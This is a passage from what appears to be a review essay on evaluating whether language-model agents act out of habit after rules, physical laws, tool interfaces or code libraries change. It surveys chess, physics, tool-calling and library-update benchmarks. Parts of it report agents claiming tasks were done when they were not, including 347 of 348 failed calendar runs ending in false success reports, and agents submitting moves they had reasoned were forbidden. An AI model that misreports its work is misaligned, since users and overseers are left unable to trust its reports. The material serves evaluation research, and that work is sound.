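Co and Konuganti found a recurring pattern in the models' reasoning traces that they call unpropagated refutation, in which the model correctly works out that a move is bad under the atomic rule but plays it anyway. In the invented position, the model would take the rook even after writing that doing so loses the queen and exposes the king to the bishop.

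The pattern also occurred when the models worked as agents. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti put the rule word for word in the system prompt and had the agent submit its move through a tool call. The agent could reason that a move failed under the stated rule and still submit it. They argue that this is a different safety problem from not knowing the rule, because an agent might likewise recognise that an action is forbidden and still carry it out.

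This failure resembles the forgotten puzzles in Leela Chess Zero, which the network solved partway through its computation and then got wrong, but here the correct judgement appears in the model's own text. *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* (Co and Konuganti) concludes that the models can partly use an explicit rule but often fail to base their choice of move on it.

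Reading traces can establish that the pattern exists, but measuring how often it occurs requires counting instances by fixed criteria. Some instances may instead be due to weak search, where the model refutes a move, fails to find a better one and plays it as the least bad option it knows. A tester can check whether the trace includes another move that the model judged to be better. If it does, weak search doesn't explain why the model played the refuted move.

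### Changed physical laws

In atomic chess, the prompt states the new rule. Three tests with altered physics hide the new law, so the agent or model has to infer it from what it observes. This makes a wrong answer much harder to interpret, because the agent or model may have fallen back on ordinary physics, or the law may have been too hard to find.

#### Worlds with a hidden law

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 simulated worlds in which particles move under mostly unusual forces. In one, the force keeps switching between attraction and repulsion, and in another, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. In each of up to 16 rounds, the agent places test particles and reads off their slightly noisy positions. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. The agent passes if the program's error on new particles is below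 a threshold and a judge model gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10.

Each of the eleven models had five attempts at every world. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50.0% within five, while GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%. None of the other nine passed more than 9.1% even with five attempts.

The opening prompt warns that the laws may differ from our own, so an agent that assumed ordinary physics would be ignoring that warning. Few of the published answers appear to make this mistake. Wiemann and colleagues print one final answer for each of the 11 worlds they made public, and eight of these answers failed. Two of the eight give an ordinary inverse-square attraction for worlds that follow a different law. Others are wrong in ways that don't resemble textbook physics, such as a constant outward push in a world where the particles attract each other.

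One of the two inverse-square answers is doubtful evidence of habit. Qwen3.5 gave it in a world built from an unusual field equation, and the judge marked down the explanation because it described an ordinary law. But the model's program predicted the motion of new particles almost perfectly. If the ordinary law predicts what happens, the habitual answer is hardly wrong, and a tester applying the filter would have to discard the case or probe it where the two laws predict different motion.

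The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 read the transcripts of 50 runs in which the two best models missed the prediction threshold and name the stage where each run mainly went wrong.

| Where the run went wrong | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 3 | 5 |
| Did not extract the signal from the data | 1 | 0 |
| Saw the data but drew the wrong inference | 10 | 5 |
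| Met a contradiction and did not act on it | 8 | 2 |
| Had the right idea but wrote faulty code | 8 | 8 |

Only 8 of the 50 failures fall in the first row, and some of those came from agents that considered several unfamiliar laws but missed the right one. In the simplest inverse-square world, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct force but failed because their programs could not handle a particle passing straight through the centre.

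The cases in the fourth row are more likely to reflect habit. In the world with invisible particles, Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain. It attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion and kept the visible particles as the only source. In another world, it worked out that the particles pulled with different strengths, then dismissed this as overfitting. One of the two models under study assigned these labels in a single reading, so the counts are rough.

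Two runs by Opus 4.7 in the switching-force world show how an agent can miss a deviation it could have found. In one run, the model noticed an oscillation in the first measurements, measured over longer times and found the law. In the other, it decided early that the force was constant, which led it to choose ever shorter measurements, over which the switching is invisible.

#### Exploring without a task

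Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, removed both the task and the warning. In their framework, LongChang, an agent freely explores a simulated room with movable balls and boxes and reports what it learns. One of the 15 scenes follows ordinary physics, and each of the others changes one law. In one of them heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another every third contact between the red and blue balls throws both upward. The agent has up to 100 turns to push, throw and hold objects, and it can design its own instruments. A report counts as a discovery only if it states the law correctly and the recorded experiments support its claims.

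In the altered scenes, GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other eleven models made none. Those zeros are partly due to the scoring. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 16.7% of its runs, but the judge did not accept the supporting evidence in any of its reports. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from the same developer as GPT-6 Astra, so a second judge from another developer would have made the comparison more convincing.

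Most of Astra's failures look like partial discovery rather than habit. The judge found that 97.6% of its reports claimed no more than the experiments supported, and they failed because the law they gave was incomplete. In one report, for example, Astra established that the red balls it had tested attract each other but didn't work out how the force depends on distance. An agent relying on ordinary physics would have reported no attraction at all.

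A scene with a hidden force comes closer to such a test case. The force pushes the red ball north, but any push or throw in the room switches it off for ten seconds. In one run, Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball start moving by itself and carried on with its planned tests. Astra saw a similar restart, postponed its planned test, measured the delay and found the rule. Gemini's runs averaged only 10.9 turns, so haste may have caused it to miss things as much as habit did.

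Yang and colleagues then gave Astra a task, a warning that the laws might differ and a clue about each scene. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6%, and it used fewer turns. So not knowing what to look for accounted for some of the failures, but most runs with a clue still made no discovery. Raising the limit to 500 turns made no difference, because Astra stopped after about 40 either way. Preventing it from building instruments cut its discovery rate from 16.7% to 4.8%.

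The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on the ordinary scene, either for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary motion without enough support. DeepSeek Flash inferred that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled farther across it, but the ball was already moving before each push.

#### Ordinary physics in the arithmetic

The clearest sign of models falling back on ordinary physics comes from *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read 10 to 12 plain descriptions of what an observer would see in a world with different physical laws. The models had to infer the laws, restate them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations and review their own work. Each stage ran in a fresh session that contained only the model's earlier answers. Each model had five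 trials in each of three worlds.

| World | Law | Trials passed | Sign of ordinary physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A push sets an object's speed, and the object stops when the push ends | 6 of 15 | Gemini inferred the ordinary law (F = ma) in 4 of 5 trials |
| Aristotelian mechanics | Heavy things fall faster, and smoke rises because up is where it belongs | 6 of 15 | Newtonian ideas appeared in several rules and predictions |
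| Decay World | Every measured quantity shrinks by 1% per second | 0 of 15 | 23 of 60 numerical predictions had the right direction but the wrong size |

In Decay World, where things shrink over time, no prediction had the wrong direction, but the models often calculated the amount with a formula from ordinary physics. Suppose a weight on a spring swings 10 cm to each side. After 100 seconds, the world's law gives 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 cm. In ordinary physics, the energy of a spring is proportional to the square of its swing. If a model applies the 1% loss per second to the energy instead of the swing, the swing shrinks only half as fast, and the model gets 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6 cm.

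Zhang found that the wrong sizes most often came from this kind of step. These errors are good evidence of habit because the habitual formula gives a particular wrong number, which a random slip would rarely produce. The models mostly kept energy out of the rules they inferred, and they included a hidden quantity of this kind in only one of the eight trials that failed at the first stage. They mostly introduced the ordinary formula later, during the calculation.

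In the F = mv world, none of the 45 numerical predictions had this error. One difference is that Decay World applies a single rule to springs, heat, spinning tops and orbits, each of which has its own formula in ordinary physics. A tester who changes one equation in one setting may therefore miss a habit that appears when the agent has to apply the change in several settings.

The pass counts are less useful, because a trial could fail for reasons other than habit. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three of them because its list of rules was badly organised. The marking also forbade certain words, even in a denial, so when Claude wrote in the Aristotelian world that it would not silently import the standard answer that a feather falls like an iron ball, Zhang counted the sentence as a leak of ordinary physics. A test for habit shouldn't penalise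 an agent for recognising the habit and setting it aside.

The models' own reviews were little help in finding mistakes. In each world, the model finished by reporting no errors in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one. With only five trials per model, these figures are descriptive and can't be used to rank the models.

### Choosing a design

These studies differ in how the agent learns of the change, how much of a task it carries out and whether the changed world already existed. Each choice affects what researchers can conclude from a failure.

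#### Stating the rule or hiding it

When the prompt states the changed rule, the tester knows that the agent had the information, so a habitual action is easy to interpret. But the test is less realistic, because a prompt that opens with "captures explode" draws attention to the change, whereas an agent at work may have to notice one line in a long document. A hidden law tests whether the agent notices the change, but DiscoverPhysics and LongChang show that most failures then have explanations other than habit.

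A tester can run each case in two forms, one that states the change in the prompt and one that puts the same statement where an ordinary lookup would find it. If the agent succeeds only in the first form, it can apply the rule but has trouble finding or noticing it. Failure in both forms means the agent has trouble applying the rule. The guided runs in LongChang come close to this design, but they added a task, a warning and a clue all at once, so the improvement could have come from any of them.

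#### A whole episode or one frozen moment

Agents rarely take the same path twice, so a mistake at step 14 of one run may not appear in the next. To deal with this, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, ran agents in six existing test environments and looked for situations that tended to cause mistakes. They saved the agent's full context just before each risky decision: its instructions, its earlier steps and the current screen. They then gave this context to a model and asked only for the next action.

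In one of their cases, an agent has to message several colleagues about invalid passwords. After messaging Mike, it clicks to open a chat with Mark, but the click fails and the screen still shows Mike's chat. The agent then sends Mike the message meant for Mark, including the password. This is an everyday conflict case, because clicking on a name usually opens that person's chat. To make a matched pair, the tester would change only the screen, so that the second version shows Mark's chat.

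Frozen moments are easy to repeat, and every model faces the same decision, so a tester can run one case 50 times and compare models fairly. Atomic chess has the same advantage, since each position is a single decision and the earlier moves don't matter.

But testing an agent at a single frozen moment removes much of its chance to avoid or correct a mistake. It might have checked the screen earlier, or noticed the error one step later and apologised to Mike. The saved history may also come from a different model that works in another style, and an agent may respond differently to another model's mistakes than to its own. If the history already contains the page with the deciding fact, the test can't show whether the agent would have opened it. Zhang and colleagues chose situations already known to cause trouble, so the failure rate on their cases is a poor guide to how often agents fail in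 ordinary work.

A sensible order is to run whole episodes first to find where agents go wrong, freeze those moments to measure the failure precisely, and then return to whole episodes to see whether the agent would have caught the mistake.

#### A known variant or a new one

Known variants such as atomic chess come with thousands of real games and engines that can rate any move, so the tester doesn't have to invent positions or argue about the right answer. But models have also been trained on text about these variants, and a good score might come from remembered atomic openings. A known variant is therefore better for demonstrating the failure than for ruling it out. Most of the training text about Aristotelian mechanics explains why it is wrong, which further complicates its use as a test.

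Variants also differ in which habits they overturn. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan compared how much 11 individually weighted features of a playing strategy contributed to winning in seven chess variants. Six features helped under some rules and hurt under others, and the most valuable feature changed in five of the seven variants. A tester can therefore choose a variant to suit the habit under study.

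Gu and Yuan also asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to predict the importance of these features from a description of the rules. Its rankings were almost unrelated to the true ones, with a rank correlation of 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match. Gu and Yuan interpret this as overgeneralising from ordinary chess, but random guessing would produce about the same correlation. Their interpretation also requires the model's rankings to resemble the ranking for ordinary chess, which this correlation doesn't measure.

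A newly invented rule removes most of the worry that a model is answering from memory, but it makes the answers harder to prepare and mark. The designer must ensure that the rule is clear and that its consequences can be worked out. In Zhang's study, two judge models marked every answer, and people settled the disputes. They agreed with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes in the Aristotelian world, and with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 in the F = mv world. Neither judge was reliable across worlds, which a tester using only one of them would not have discovered.

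Asking for an answer that a program can check is safer, but the form of the check matters. In a test with ordinary chess rules, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the model one position as a line of text. The model submits its move through a tool call, and only an exact match with the answer key counts. This method is simple and objective, but it scores a slightly inferior move the same as a catastrophic one. Win% loss, which measures how much a move lowers the estimated chance of winning, distinguishes the two. For a test of habit, the key should also list the habitual answer to every case.

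## Testing with changed tools and software interfaces

Agents at work mostly use software, which changes far more often than the rules of chess. Software is also easy to test with, because a tester can rename a field in minutes. A program can then compare the stored result with the request, so nobody has to judge how good an action was. Because an agent may use the same tool many times, the tester can study habits the agent formed in earlier work as well as habits from training.

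### Kinds of change

An agent learns how to call a tool from the tool's definition, which lists its name, description and arguments. For each change to a tool, a tester should know whether the definition shows the change and what happens if the agent still calls the tool the old way.

| Change | Example | Does the tool definition show it? | What the old call does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed field | `attendees` becomes `guests` | Yes, if it lists the fields | Raises an error, or goes through without the value |
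| New structure | `end_time` becomes `duration_minutes` | Yes, if it lists the fields | Raises an error, or the event gets a standard length |
| New allowed values | "urgent" to "low" becomes "p0" to "p3" | Yes, if it lists the values | Raises an error, or leaves the old value in place |
| Number with a new meaning | Priority 1 was the highest and is now the lowest | Only if the description explains the scale | Stores the wrong priority without an error |
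| Reshuffled tool names | The name that used to read files now lists users | Only if it describes what each tool does | Runs the wrong tool, with an error only if the arguments don't fit |
| Removed tool | The service drops its search tool | Yes, because the tool is missing | Raises an error |

A change is silent if the service still accepts the old call without an error. The tester decides whether the first three changes in the table are silent, because a service can either reject unknown fields and values or ignore them, as some production services do. Changing the meaning of a number is almost always silent; for example, 1 is a valid priority on both scales.

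The clearest test of habit is a change that the tool definition shows but that causes no error when the agent makes the old call. The agent can see the new name, and no error message prompts it to reconsider. If the old call raises an error, as in the renaming experiments by Gu and colleagues, the test mostly measures how well the agent recovers. If only the documentation shows the change, the test also measures whether the agent checks the documentation.

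The tool's definition must not contradict itself. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) includes a test in which a tool's description still contains an example with the old field names. An agent that follows the example is using information from the definition, so a tester can't assume the error comes from habit.

Real interfaces already differ in such ways. Xu, Yin and colleagues point out in *Experience Rot* (2026) that priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces to the to-do app Todoist, while priority 4 is the highest in others. Similarly, Python numbers the days of the week from Monday and JavaScript from Sunday.

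### An experiment with out-of-date experience

Xu and colleagues tested whether an agent's own successful work makes it fail after a silent change. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differ in one detail. The agent first completes a task on one version and then gets a similar task in the same conversation. The experiment has three arms:

- With valid experience, both tasks run on the same version.
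- With out-of-date experience, the service switches versions between the tasks.
- With no experience, the agent gets only the final task.

The final tasks are the same in all three arms, so the runs with valid and out-of-date experience differ only in which version the agent used for its earlier work. Each change is also tested in both directions, because a model may already be more likely to use `attendees` from pretraining. A test that only renamed `attendees` to `guests` could not separate that tendency from the effect of the earlier task.

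An earlier task counts only if the agent solves it within ten attempts. In the final task, the agent can search the current documentation with one call and read the stored result with another. The six models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash, and the whole study included 12,624 episodes.

#### One run, call by call

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed as follows:

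1. On version A, the agent schedules a meeting with Frank and Paul and puts them under `attendees`. The service accepts the call and stores both participants.
2. The service switches to version B, which calls the field `guests`. No message announces this.
3. The user asks for a 60-minute event called "Security Review" with Grace and Erin. The tool definition now lists `title`, `start_time`, `duration_minutes` and `guests`.
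4. The agent calls the tool with Grace and Erin under `attendees`.
5. The service replies that it has accepted the call, but it ignores the unknown field and stores an event without participants.
6. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event successfully.

Given the same request and definition but no earlier task, the same model wrote `guests` and the service stored the event correctly.

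#### Results

The table shows how often the stored result matched the request. The last column covers only the runs in which the agent's experience was out of date, and gives the share where its first attempt to change the data followed the old version.

| What changed, and where the agent could learn of it | No experience | Valid | Out-of-date | Old usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a number; incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% | 100% |
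| Meaning of a number; complete documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% | 99% |
| Field or value; complete documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% | 99% |
| Field or value; tool definition and complete documentation | 100% | 100% | 49% | 69% |

Incomplete documentation gives a number's range, such as the integers 1 to 4 for priority, but not its meaning. Without experience, the agents used their defaults from pretraining. They always succeeded when 1 stood for January, but only 40% of the time when 0 did. Success fell from 100% to 17% when the service measured an event's length in seconds instead of minutes. Valid experience removed these errors, but agents with out-of-date experience did worse than agents with none.

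The 23% is weaker evidence of a bad habit than it looks. In these runs, the earlier request stated what the number meant "for this service", and neither the final request nor the documentation contradicted it. Repeating the rule was a sensible guess, and the agent's only fault was not checking the stored result. The 49% is stronger evidence, because the definition listed the right field or values and agents without experience almost always used them.

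The experienced agents had mostly stopped searching the documentation. Agents without experience searched it in every run where it was the only source for the field names, and in 70% of runs where it explained a number's new meaning. At most 6% of experienced agents searched it first, whether or not their experience was still valid. In one run, a GLM agent noticed that the definition no longer listed `duration_minutes` but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

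Success depended mostly on whether the agent did a read-back, which means checking the stored result after acting. Among runs where the tool definition showed the change or the documentation explained a number's new meaning, 97 followed the old version and then read the result back, and 94 of those succeeded. Another 184 followed the old version without reading the result back, and 183 of those failed. Across the four rows of the table, between 22% and 43% of runs with out-of-date experience included a read-back.

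When the change was visible in the definition or explained in the documentation, Qwen3.8-Flash followed the old version in 88% of its first attempts but still succeeded every time, because it always read back the result and corrected it. MiniMax-M3 followed the old version in 95% of its first attempts, never read back the result, and succeeded in 5% of runs. A tester who looked only at final success would have missed Qwen's habit of following the old version.

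Users would usually not have learned of the failures from the agent's final message. With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs with out-of-date experience ended in a false success report, in which the agent says the task is done when it is not. With incomplete documentation, 92% did.

One change, to the mail service, did no harm. The two versions differed in who received a reply if the agent didn't specify the recipients. Agents with out-of-date experience specified them every time, so their usual action was right in both versions. These runs weren't conflict cases, so they couldn't test the habit, and Xu and colleagues reported them separately.

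#### Other forms of memory

An agent may also keep its experience outside the conversation. Xu and colleagues stored agents' experience of an earlier task in four ways, then gave the agents final tasks that depended on it, such as inviting "my review panel" again.

| Where the experience was | Valid | Out-of-date | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 100% | 47% | 53 |
| Memory file the agent wrote | 99% | 72% | 27 |
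| Three retrieved entries from that file | 96% | 76% | 20 |
| Script the agent wrote, with a note | 91% | 61% | 30 |

Agents working from notes or scripts looked things up in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% of runs in the same conversation. They nearly always remembered the right people or values. When they failed, it was mostly because they used the old interface.

More practice before a silent change lowered the success rate after it, from 46% with one earlier task in the conversation to 33% with three and 26% with ten. A test with a single earlier task may therefore underestimate the problem for an agent that has been running all day.

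#### Remedies

Xu and colleagues then tried to prevent the failures. The table covers five changes with complete documentation and four with incomplete documentation, all tested with out-of-date experience in the conversation. Effort is measured in model calls, and the same tasks took about three calls with valid experience.

| What they added | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
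|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | – | – |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 | – | – |
| The same instruction beside the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Instruction to read back and correct the result | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |
| Service returns the stored object after each write | 79% | 4.6 | – | – |

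Telling the agents in a notice that the service had been updated, and referring them to the documentation, raised success by only four points, so they were not failing merely because nobody had mentioned an update.

The instruction to read the documentation worked only when it was placed next to the request. When it was in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. Their success rate was also lower than with no instruction. Perhaps reading the old interface's documentation made the agents more confident in that interface, but Xu and colleagues did not establish the cause.

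The instruction barely helped when the documentation lacked the answer, even when it was placed beside the request. When nothing had changed and earlier experience was still valid, the instruction raised model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 per task and input text by 40%.

Read-back was the only remedy that helped substantially under both kinds of documentation. The agents still made the old call first, then found the mismatch and repaired it, which is why the number of calls rose so much. Repairing the mistake afterwards is acceptable for a calendar entry but not for a payment or an email, where the first call may already cause harm.

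Returning the stored object gives the agent the same information without an extra call, but the agent still has to act on it. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the service returned an object showing the wrong state and the agent didn't try again.

#### Histories written by researchers

In many studies of agent memory, researchers write the agent's earlier conversation themselves instead of having the agent do the work. This takes fewer resources and gives every model the same history. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same tasks with out-of-date experience.

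| Earlier task | Read-back in the final task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Done by the agent itself | 30% | 46% |
| Written by researchers, with a read-back | 84% | 88% |
| Written by researchers, without a read-back | 17% | 58% |

A careful researcher who writes a history for the agent will naturally show the agent checking the result after making the call. The tested agent then copies the check along with the call, and the check catches the error. With the agent's own history, success was 54 points lower when the experience was out of date than when it was valid. With the researcher's history, the gap was only 11 points, so a tester using it would have detected about a fifth of the drop.

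Even with the check removed, agents read back less often after the written history than after their own work but still succeeded more often, so something else in the written history must have weakened the habit of reading back. Testers who write histories, or freeze moments from another model's runs, should compare a sample with histories the tested agent produced itself.

#### Limits of the experiment

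The services are small and synthetic. Each pair of versions differs in one detail, whereas real updates often change several things at once and make some calls fail visibly. The tasks are short, and all six models ran in the same simple harness, which had no planning or verification step. Xu and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance for most conditions with complete documentation, but not for those with incomplete documentation.

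The largest gap is that none of the six was a top-tier model. Qwen's perfect score suggests that a model with a strong habit of checking can avoid the damage. The strongest models may well have that habit, but a tester can't assume so, and the experiment is simple enough to repeat on them.

### When the old call fails visibly

Some tests of stronger models return an error when the agent makes the old call. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of equivalent scheduling tools, only one of which worked at a time. The working group changed without warning during a 90-turn session, and any call to another group returned a bare failure message. At each change after the first, some copies of the session kept the same working group as a control.

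A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one working tool and any supporting tools the task required, and did nothing the user hadn't asked for. The table shows the share of turns after turn 40 that were complete.

| Model | Same group keeps working | An earlier group works again | A group that never worked before |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
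| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |

The weaker models often settled on a fixed routine that left out the group that now worked, even though their calls kept failing. GPT-5.5 usually found that group but kept calling the others too. The extra calls are wasteful and may hit rate limits, but this isn't the same failure, since the work still gets done.

Ye's main score doesn't show this difference. It multiplies together the shares of an agent's tool calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that sends half its calls to the right group after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if it completes every turn. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14. It sent 52% of its calls to the working group when an earlier group returned, and the same share in the control, where the working group stayed the same. GPT-5.5 was splitting its calls between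 groups even without a change, so the change can't have caused its low score when an earlier group returned.

A short instruction to reuse the last tool that worked and switch groups after a failure raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. It hardly helped the other two models. The two stronger models could follow a better policy when told to. But the policy depends on seeing a failure, and a silent change doesn't produce one, so these results don't show how GPT-5.5 would handle the renamed calendar field.

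Error messages don't guarantee recovery either. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ProEvolve, a system that generates successive versions of a shopping service by adding tools and shortcuts and by removing tools. After removals, GPT-5's success rate fell from 56% to 45%, while its tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6 per task. The paper attributes the extra calls to repeated attempts to use the removed tools.

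They also gave agents records of their work on earlier versions, either in full or as summaries. Most models then made fewer tool calls but did no better, and some did worse. This agrees with the result for memory files in *Experience Rot*. It is less precise, though, because most agents failed many tasks even on the original version. Among the exceptions, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved with both kinds of record, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved with full records but got worse with summaries.

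### Missing names and misleading names

A tester can also replace tool names with meaningless codes. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 system tools with names such as `fn_x9` and no descriptions, so the agents had to learn what each tool did by trying it. Each episode had five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task, and counted as complete only if the agent solved all five. Each model attempted 20 episodes per condition.

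The researchers then made the test harder by reshuffling a quarter of the names between tasks, making 15% of valid calls time out, and requiring the agent to finish some tasks within ten steps of starting a timer. The first column of figures shows averages across 15 models.

| Condition | All models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
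| Meaningless names | 32% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Meaningless names, reshuffled between tasks | 23% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Meaningless names, random timeouts | 26% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Meaningless names, time limit | 19% | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| All difficulties together | 3% | 0% | 20% | 25% |

About two-thirds of the fall from 93% to 3% came from removing the names, before anything had changed during an episode. An agent has no default assumption about what `fn_x9` does, so it can't act on a wrong one. This condition tests how well an agent works out an unfamiliar tool, so most of the fall is not due to habit.

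A test for habit needs a familiar cue that is now misleading. The calendar service could keep `start_time` but use it for the time when invitations are sent, with a new field for the start of the meeting and documentation that explains both. Replacing `start_time` with `field_7` would instead remove the cue. An agent that struggles with `field_7` has trouble with unfamiliar interfaces, but one that manages `field_7` and still enters the meeting's start under `start_time` in the misleading version is relying on the old meaning.

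Reshuffling the codes comes closer to testing habit, because some of what the agent learned about them earlier in the episode is now wrong. In one run, Qwen 3.6 27B had used one code to search files. After a reshuffle, calls to that code returned empty results, but the model kept calling it with different search patterns.

The three strongest models coped with reshuffling alone, although it took them more effort. Claude Sonnet 5 needed 194 actions for a completed episode, compared with 116 when the names stayed the same. It also made an average of 2.3 calls per task to names that had moved. This count overstates habit, because the agent is not told about the reshuffle and often discovers it by calling an old name. Repeating the call after it has returned the wrong kind of result is better evidence of habit.

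Reasoning effort also affected the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of the episodes with reshuffled names at the lowest effort setting and 90% at the highest. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 60% to 100%. Testers should report the effort setting, because changing it can affect the result more than changing the model.

Toh and colleagues argue that even the successful agents missed an easy way to recover, which was to use each wrong result to choose the next name to try. Suppose that name A used to read files, B listed users and C tested connections. After a reshuffle, an agent that needs to read a file calls A and gets a list of users. B used to list users, so the agent could try B next, where it would get the connection test. C used to test connections, so it could then try C and find the file reader.

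In the benchmark, a reshuffle moves 7 of the 28 tools around such a loop, so finding a moved tool this way takes six extra calls. A task needs four tools, and the chance that at least one of them has moved is about 71%, so the expected average is 0.71 × 6, or about 4.2 extra calls per task. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 24 extra calls per task and Claude Sonnet 5 made about 32. Gemini chose the next name in the loop no more often than it would have by chance.

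The comparison is a little unfair because it assumes the agent has already identified every tool, which neither model had done before the first reshuffle. An agent that searches clumsily for the new name has still noticed that the old one no longer works, so missing a clever search method is a weakness in planning.

### When a whole toolset changes

Real updates often change many tools at once. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 123 real tool servers in up to five rounds, using 11 kinds of change they had observed in published software. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks on the original and rewritten servers, and a judge model scored the results from 1 to 10.

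GPT-5.4's task-completion score fell 13.7%, from 7.23 to 6.24, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell 14.4%. Claude Opus 4.6's score started at about the same level but fell only 5.3%. Adding a tool lowered scores by almost one point on average, while removing tools or arguments made little difference.

These drops probably have other causes and so don't support *Experience Rot*. The agents had no earlier experience with the original servers, and the rewriting was supposed to keep old calls working, so they usually had no outdated action to repeat. Liu and colleagues found no significant rise in invalid calls or poor tool choices. Planning errors and misreadings of tool results each rose by about 35%, which suggests the agents had trouble with larger and more complicated toolsets.

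In one example, the agent did worse because it followed the new description. The original ticket tool found all trains from Beijing to Shanghai when given the city names. The new description mentioned that the agent could look up station codes first. The agent looked them up, searched only one station in each city, and missed the other trains.

The researchers also ran three models on 50 older releases of real servers, where the models scored 4% to 12% lower than on the current releases. They take this as confirmation that the problem exists outside their simulation, but the older releases may simply be harder to use.

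A tester who sees such a drop can check how much of it comes from the form of the calls. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) reorganises tool definitions and finds that some models keep calling the original tool names. It then reruns the tasks with a harness that carries out a wrongly written call if it is clear which original action the agent meant. If success rises, the agent had picked the right action but written it in the wrong form. The difference was by far the largest where all the tools were merged into one, mainly because of Qwen3 and the smaller Qwen2.5 models.

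### Updated code libraries

Testers can use the many real changes to programming libraries, which are documented and dated. They can choose changes made after a model's training data ends, so that the data covers only the old version.

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to functions in eight Python libraries: 45 functions that developers had removed or advised against using, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. Eleven models each wrote a short example program for every change, given either a brief description of it or that description plus the full documentation. A judge model decided whether each program at least tried to use the updated function, and the researchers ran the programs that did.

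| Information in the prompt | Programs that tried the updated function | Share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

Asking the models to reason step by step and then check their own code further raised the share of programs that ran, to about 74%. Modified functions were the hardest group. With documentation, 87% of the programs for this group tried the new form, and 58% of these ran.

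Ashik and colleagues conclude that outdated patterns persist even when the prompt contains the right information, but their error counts support this only weakly. With the best prompt, 195 of 2,970 programs did not try the updated function. Of those 195, 16.4% (about 1% of all programs) used only the old function, 12.3% mixed old and new, and 42.1% ignored the update in some other way, which may include calling a modified function with its old arguments. Even if habit caused all the errors in these three groups, they would make up less than 5% of all programs. The judge disagreed with human reviewers in 8.6% of the cases they checked, so a figure this small is unreliable.

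Most of the failures came later, when programs that did use the updated function did not run. Almost half of those failures were unrelated to the update, and many were syntax errors. The models are also old and mostly small, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, so the overall rates probably don't apply to current agents.

The usual version is sometimes the newer one. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programs that had to run with stated versions of several libraries, some of them older than the versions in the original code. When the required version is older, a model that knows the newer functions has to avoid them. Models did better when they adapted a working program from another version than when they wrote one from scratch.

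Whether a program runs is a poor measure of success when a software change can alter its result without causing an error. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 documented changes to Python, Node.js and the database SQLite, many of which are of this kind. After one Python update, for example, a program that used to print a priority as `Priority.HIGH` prints `3`.

Chen and colleagues assembled every possible repair from a fixed menu of code fragments and checked how many wrong ones would pass a test. With typical inputs, 41% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one input chosen from the release note, where the old and new behaviour differ, cut this to 6.5%. The typical inputs missed so many wrong repairs because a wrong repair gives the right answer on most of them, the same problem that unfiltered chess positions had.

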